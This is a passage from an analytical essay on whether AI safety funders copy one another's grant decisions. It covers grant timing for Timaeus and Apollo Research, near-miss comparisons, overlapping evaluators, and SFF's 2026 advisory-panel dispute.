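If *e* is 30 percent, two independent funders both miss 9 percent of good projects. That share rises to about 20 percent if the smaller funder copies the larger one half the time, and to 30 percent if it always copies, because it then catches none of the good projects the larger one missed (own calculations). Shared information probably gives a result in between, since two funders who never spoke to each other can still rely on the same misleading reference.

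Mowshowitz expects "correlated mistakes," among other things, if new donors give their money to large, cautious regranting organizations. He adds that these organizations worry about negative selection, meaning that a project still seeking money may have already failed another funder's investigation. Acting on this worry means deferring to other funders' refusals, which is risky because outsiders rarely know the reasons for them.

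Different evidence would point to each explanation:

| Evidence | Deference | Shared information | Independent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | One funder gives soon after hearing of the other's grant | Both give soon after the same application or referral | No regular order |
| Notes on the decision | Cite the other grant, with little investigation | Same documents or referees, separate reasoning | Different documents and reasons |
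| One funder changes its mind | The other usually does too | The other does if it learns the same new facts | The other usually carries on |
| Mistakes | The same ones | The same ones where the information was wrong | Mostly different ones |

Public grant records show only the approximate timing of grants. Good Ventures' exits in 2024 are a poor test of what happens when a leading funder changes its mind. Moskovitz explained them largely by his own limited energy and attention, so other donors had little new judgment of the grantees to copy.

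### The order of grants to Timaeus and Apollo Research

Timaeus is the best-known case of small funders supporting an organization before a larger one did. Four of Manifund's regrantors provided its initial $143,000 in August 2023, SFF recommended a grant that fall, and Coefficient Giving made larger grants in 2025. Timaeus then merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

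It's unlikely that SFF simply followed the regrantors. SFF's 2026 round took about five months from the application deadline to decisions, and if the 2023 round was similar, Timaeus had already applied to SFF by the time the regrantors gave. Coefficient Giving waited much longer. By 2025 its staff could read two years of Timaeus's research, so they needed other people's opinions less. The early grants may still have been essential, because without them there might have been no research to read. A small funder can cause a large funder's grant in this way without influencing its judgment.

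Manifund (2026) treats the regrants like an early stake in a company and calculates that the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting. This credits the regrantors with about 5 percent of Resolution's $160 million grant (own calculation), but that grant also pays for Geoffrey Irving's team, which came from elsewhere. A later grant is also a circular measure of success if funders copy one another, since a project that everyone backed because the first funder did would score as well as a good one.

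Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received its grants in the opposite order. Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000 between August and December 2023, after it had received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. The regrants were about 14 percent of the combined total (own calculation). Two of the three regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, had also backed Timaeus, in that case before the largest funder did. Hubinger is an alignment researcher at Anthropic and could judge Apollo's work himself. The order of the grants alone is as consistent with independent agreement as with deference.

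Manifund's regrantors also provided the first outside money for ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy that was then running on $35,000 a year. Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving funded it later. Neuronpedia, which builds tools for looking inside AI models, started with $2,500 from the regrantors and later received money from the Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

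Manifund picked all of these successes from a program of 331 grants, for a post raising money for more regranting. It had an AI model rank the grants in hindsight and described six of the best. It called Apollo "less exciting" because other funders had come first, so the selection leans toward cases where the regrantors led. Nobody has published a list of projects that the regrantors funded and no other funder then supported.

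### Comparing winners with near-misses

Economists deal with this problem by comparing applicants who won a grant with similar ones who didn't. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) did so for small companies that applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy, using the department's rankings of the applicants. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent. Howell concluded that investors probably weren't treating the grant as a seal of approval. The money let companies build prototypes, which reduced investors' doubts. Two years of research may have done the same for Timaeus.

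In *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* (2014), James Andreoni, Abigail Payne and Sarah Smith compared British charities that won lottery grants with charities that applied unsuccessfully. They found that the grants didn't displace other income overall, and that small charities benefited most. Neither study covers a field in which one funder supplies more than half the money, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to AI safety.

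A similar comparison is almost possible for AI safety. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a program housed at Manifund, finished giving $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, according to Manifund, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. In a year or two, someone could check how many in each group had found other funders, but the groups are small. At Howell's rates, about six of the 33 winners and six of the 58 others would find them (own calculation), and chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

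The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offers another possible comparison group. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn funded, to connect organizations with other donors. But those donors can read the list, so an organization on it already has a kind of endorsement.

### Advice and referrals

The longest-running case of deference in the field is that of Good Ventures to Open Philanthropy. According to Oliver Habryka, Good Ventures historically turned down almost none of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended. He suspected that Good Ventures also had some influence on Open Philanthropy's judgments once the two began to disagree, because staff who must stay aligned with Good Ventures may gradually misjudge work that it dislikes. Luke Muehlhauser said in the same exchange that even the AI-focused staff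 often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and that they had never decided by majority vote.

In late 2024, Open Philanthropy was advising 20-odd other philanthropists. They declined most of its recommendations, but a project may need only one of them to accept. If ten donors hear about a project and each independently accepts 15 percent of projects, there is an 80 percent chance that at least one will accept it (own calculation).

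These donors weren't deferring blindly. But a donor can reject most of Open Philanthropy's suggestions and still choose only from among them, and so never fund a project that Open Philanthropy overlooked. It is not public how many of the 20 donors also looked for projects themselves. Muehlhauser described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his organization advised, which suggests that many of the others had narrower interests.

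Longview Philanthropy sometimes treated another funder's presence as a reason to give. For its Emerging Challenges Fund, which is now closing, Longview asked the usual questions about impact, but also whether a project had a public case that would appeal to a wide range of donors and whether it would "benefit from diverse funding". A grantee could, for example, point to the fund's roughly 2,000 donors as proof of its independence from major funders and the AI industry. Longview said that its grantees often, but not always, met this last criterion.

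This test tends to raise overlap even if funders don't defer to one another, because an organization with no major funder has little need to prove its independence from one. The fund's 2,171 donors in 2025 gave about $690 each on average (own calculation), but Longview's staff chose the six grants, so the donations don't represent 2,171 separate judgments about the grantees.

The Long-Term Future Fund forwarded applications to other funders more than it shared opinions. When it closed, it sent almost all of its live applications to Lightcone Commons, if the applicants had agreed. Its managers had also been advising new funds regularly. A forwarded application gives the next funder information but leaves the funding decision open. But the managers clearly expected donors to defer to a familiar name. *Closing the LTFF* explains that they retired the name because the fund's record mostly reflected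 particular people's judgment, and a new team would have inherited a reputation it hadn't earned.

BlueDot offers to introduce the projects it seeds to Coefficient Giving and Longview. An introduction is closer to an endorsement than a forwarded application is, since BlueDot presumably wouldn't introduce a project it thought was failing. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic are running a joint call in which a single decision commits both funders' money, so their agreement doesn't have to be inferred.

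### How SFF's evaluators treat other funders' decisions

The public accounts from SFF's 2026 round contain more complaints about evaluators ignoring the largest funder than about copying it. One evaluator wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that recommenders (SFF's term for evaluators) paid too little attention to how much money applicants had left and whether a grant would merely replace Good Ventures' money. The software didn't show this, and SFF didn't train people to think about it. Good Ventures is often happy for flexible donors to skip the organizations it fully funds and support good projects it won't fund.

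The same evaluator thought that recommenders knew less about particular organizations than professional grantmakers do. Most recommenders were new to the job, and nobody at SFF followed an applicant from year to year. If that's right, some of the overlap between SFF and Coefficient Giving comes from evaluators who liked an organization and didn't know, or didn't ask, how well funded it was, and SFF could also repeat a mistake that another funder has already discovered. Another evaluator from the round endorsed the whole critique, and Mowshowitz called its specific criticisms valid while remaining positive about SFF overall.

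However, evaluators who are short of time could reasonably use another funder's grant as a shortcut. SFF told evaluators to expect 30 hours of work. They had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and form opinions on at least 50. Even with no meetings and no skimming, that leaves 36 minutes for each of the 50 (own calculation). The critic never read an application in full and said that recommenders often worked from AI summaries. An evaluator in an early SFF round wrote that reputations and relationships within effective altruism had strongly influenced the decisions, although SFF has no formal tie to the movement.

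More than 95 percent of the applications that SFF's evaluators assessed in past rounds had already received a Speculation Grant, so at least one Speculator, SFF's term for the people who approve those grants, had backed each of them. Evaluators can add an application that no Speculator backed, but only if they come across it and think it is worth the trouble.

### Named evaluators on Lightcone Commons

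Deference in the S-process is explicit. Evaluators describe how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and the funder describes how valuable it would be to let each evaluator allocate another dollar. The software can then show the funder the results of many different ways of delegating the money, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2023, *Launching Lightspeed Grants* described a similar choice for donors, who could follow selected evaluators, bring their own or pick projects directly.

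*Lightcone Commons* mainly asks funders to follow other people's judgments. A funder might follow Alice's recommendations until her next one looks no better than Bob's, then follow both until Carol's looks as good. Any grant database would count two funders who follow the same person separately, even though both relied on that person's judgment.

Suppose one funder gives $10 million entirely on Alice's advice, and another gives $5 million, half on Alice's advice and half on Bob's. The effective number of funders is 1.8. Applied to Alice and Bob instead, the same formula gives an effective number of judges of 1.4, because 83 percent of the money follows Alice's advice (own calculations). There could also be more judges than funders. One funder who divides $15 million equally among five evaluators has five judges.

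Alice and Bob may not be independent either. Evaluators can read one another's rankings by default, and Lightcone Commons encourages them to debate. Debate should correct some factual errors, but it may also draw evaluators toward whoever argues best. If each evaluator saved a ranking before reading the others', readers could see how much the debate changed it.

People with budgets for urgent grants on the platform have a more direct reason to predict what the evaluators will think. They get their money back if the next round funds the project, so the safest choice is a project they expect the evaluators to like. Habryka encourages funders to reduce this incentive by partly repaying grants for projects that narrowly miss being funded.

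SFF combined judgments in another way in its 2026 round, attributing $10.4 million, 16 percent of the total (own calculation), to what it calls a Synthetic Mean Recommender. The name suggests an average of the human evaluators' preferences. If so, that part of the money favored applicants with broad support among evaluators over those with one enthusiastic backer.

### People who work with several funders

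The same names come up at many of the smaller funders:

- JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program. So does Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy.
- Caleb Parikh helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, advises its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons.
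- Habryka has worked on grants for SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightspeed Grants, and now runs Lightcone Commons.
- Michael Belinsky led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program until July 2026, when he left for the OpenAI Foundation.
- Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman evaluated for SFF in both 2024 and 2025.

Such links make it likely that funders share information, but they don't prove that one defers to another. For example, Zhang's fund and Schmidt Sciences both back the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, but that doesn't show that Zhang brought one in after the other. Thirteen other partners also joined, including Amazon and the Canadian government, presumably without Zhang's involvement. Zhang may never have discussed the project with Schmidt Sciences, since advisory boards often comment on a program's general direction without seeing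 individual grants.

Few people have much experience judging AI safety projects, so several funders may hire the same person because that person is good at it. A shared adviser can also tell one funder to leave a project to another, which lowers overlap.

Insiders at Lightcone Commons could test Parikh's case, since they can see his ranking. If the Transformative AI Fund's grants match his ranking much more closely than they match the other evaluators' rankings, he is probably influencing both the fund and Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who heads the fund, is also a Lightcone Commons evaluator, so the comparison would have to include Lundin's ranking. By 1 November 2026, the fund had published no grants to compare.

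### The 2026 dispute over SFF's advisory panel

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that organizes SFF's rounds, takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps arrange and can refuse to arrange one. In 2026 it became more cautious and tried out new eligibility rules, partly to avoid funding a large share of advocacy projects. The critical evaluator found these rules confusing. SFC has said it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

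SFC wanted outside opinions on contested grants. It invited organizations that it had recommended for funding or worked with before, and nine accepted. They reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants. On each one, they gave a positive or negative opinion or abstained, and they could add comments.

SFC's early messages to Speculators and evaluators said this Advisory Organizations Panel could approve or veto grants by vote. Other applicants for SFF's money could therefore overrule recommendations on which an evaluator had spent well over 30 hours. Some evaluators objected, and decisions were delayed. One of them wrote that SFF had suggested not describing the most worrying issue publicly until SFF had a final policy in September, but didn't say what the issue was.

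On 9 September, SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had caused confusion, backlash from some evaluators and delays. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), updated the same day, states that the panel has no decision-making power and no formal role in the S-process. It calls the earlier description a miscommunication caused by confusion inside SFC, for which Ashkie takes responsibility.

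SFC, not the panel, could veto grants, and it used the panel's opinions when deciding which ones to block. SFC also typically tells Speculators and evaluators how many panel members were for and against a grant, which gives them a chance to change their minds. SFC hasn't said how many of the grants it blocked had drawn negative opinions, or how many grants went ahead despite negative opinions, so outsiders can't tell whether the panel changed many decisions.

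Four participants have agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. They vary in kind, since FAR.AI does technical research and the Foundation for American Innovation is a right-of-center think tank. Organizations in the same line of work may spot dangers that a part-time evaluator would miss, such as a campaign likely to antagonize the officials it needs to persuade. SFC shows individual responses only to its own staff and the funders, which helps participants to be frank.

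The arrangement could still narrow SFF's judgment. Panel members compete with many applicants for money, staff and attention. SFC chose them from organizations it already trusted, which makes them less likely to favor work that breaks with the field's usual approach. They also know that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who may fund them next year, can read what they wrote. Five of the nine are anonymous, so an applicant can't tell whether a rival has given an opinion on its proposal.

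FAR.AI now advises SFF's grantmaking process, which is supposed to offer an alternative to Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. But FAR.AI gets most of its known grant money from Coefficient Giving. If researchers whom Coefficient Giving selected tend to share its taste, some of that taste will reach SFF even if FAR.AI doesn't pass on Coefficient Giving's views and no one defers to another funder's judgment.

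Grantees had judged SFF applications before. Two of the six Main Track evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received a $1.6 million recommendation in that round. SFF's rules required them to recuse themselves from that decision. But evaluators propose grants, and a funder who distrusts one evaluator can follow another. The panel, by contrast, looks for reasons to reject grants, and a funder can't ignore it if SFC refuses to arrange the grant.

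This is in some tension with SFF's stated preference for projects that excite at least one evaluator. If each of the nine panel members independently had a 10 percent chance of objecting to an unusual but good project, there would be a 61 percent chance that at least one objected (own calculation). SFC would need to tolerate a fair number of objections for such projects to pass, and it hasn't published a threshold. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disruption, and to invite new and different organizations over time.
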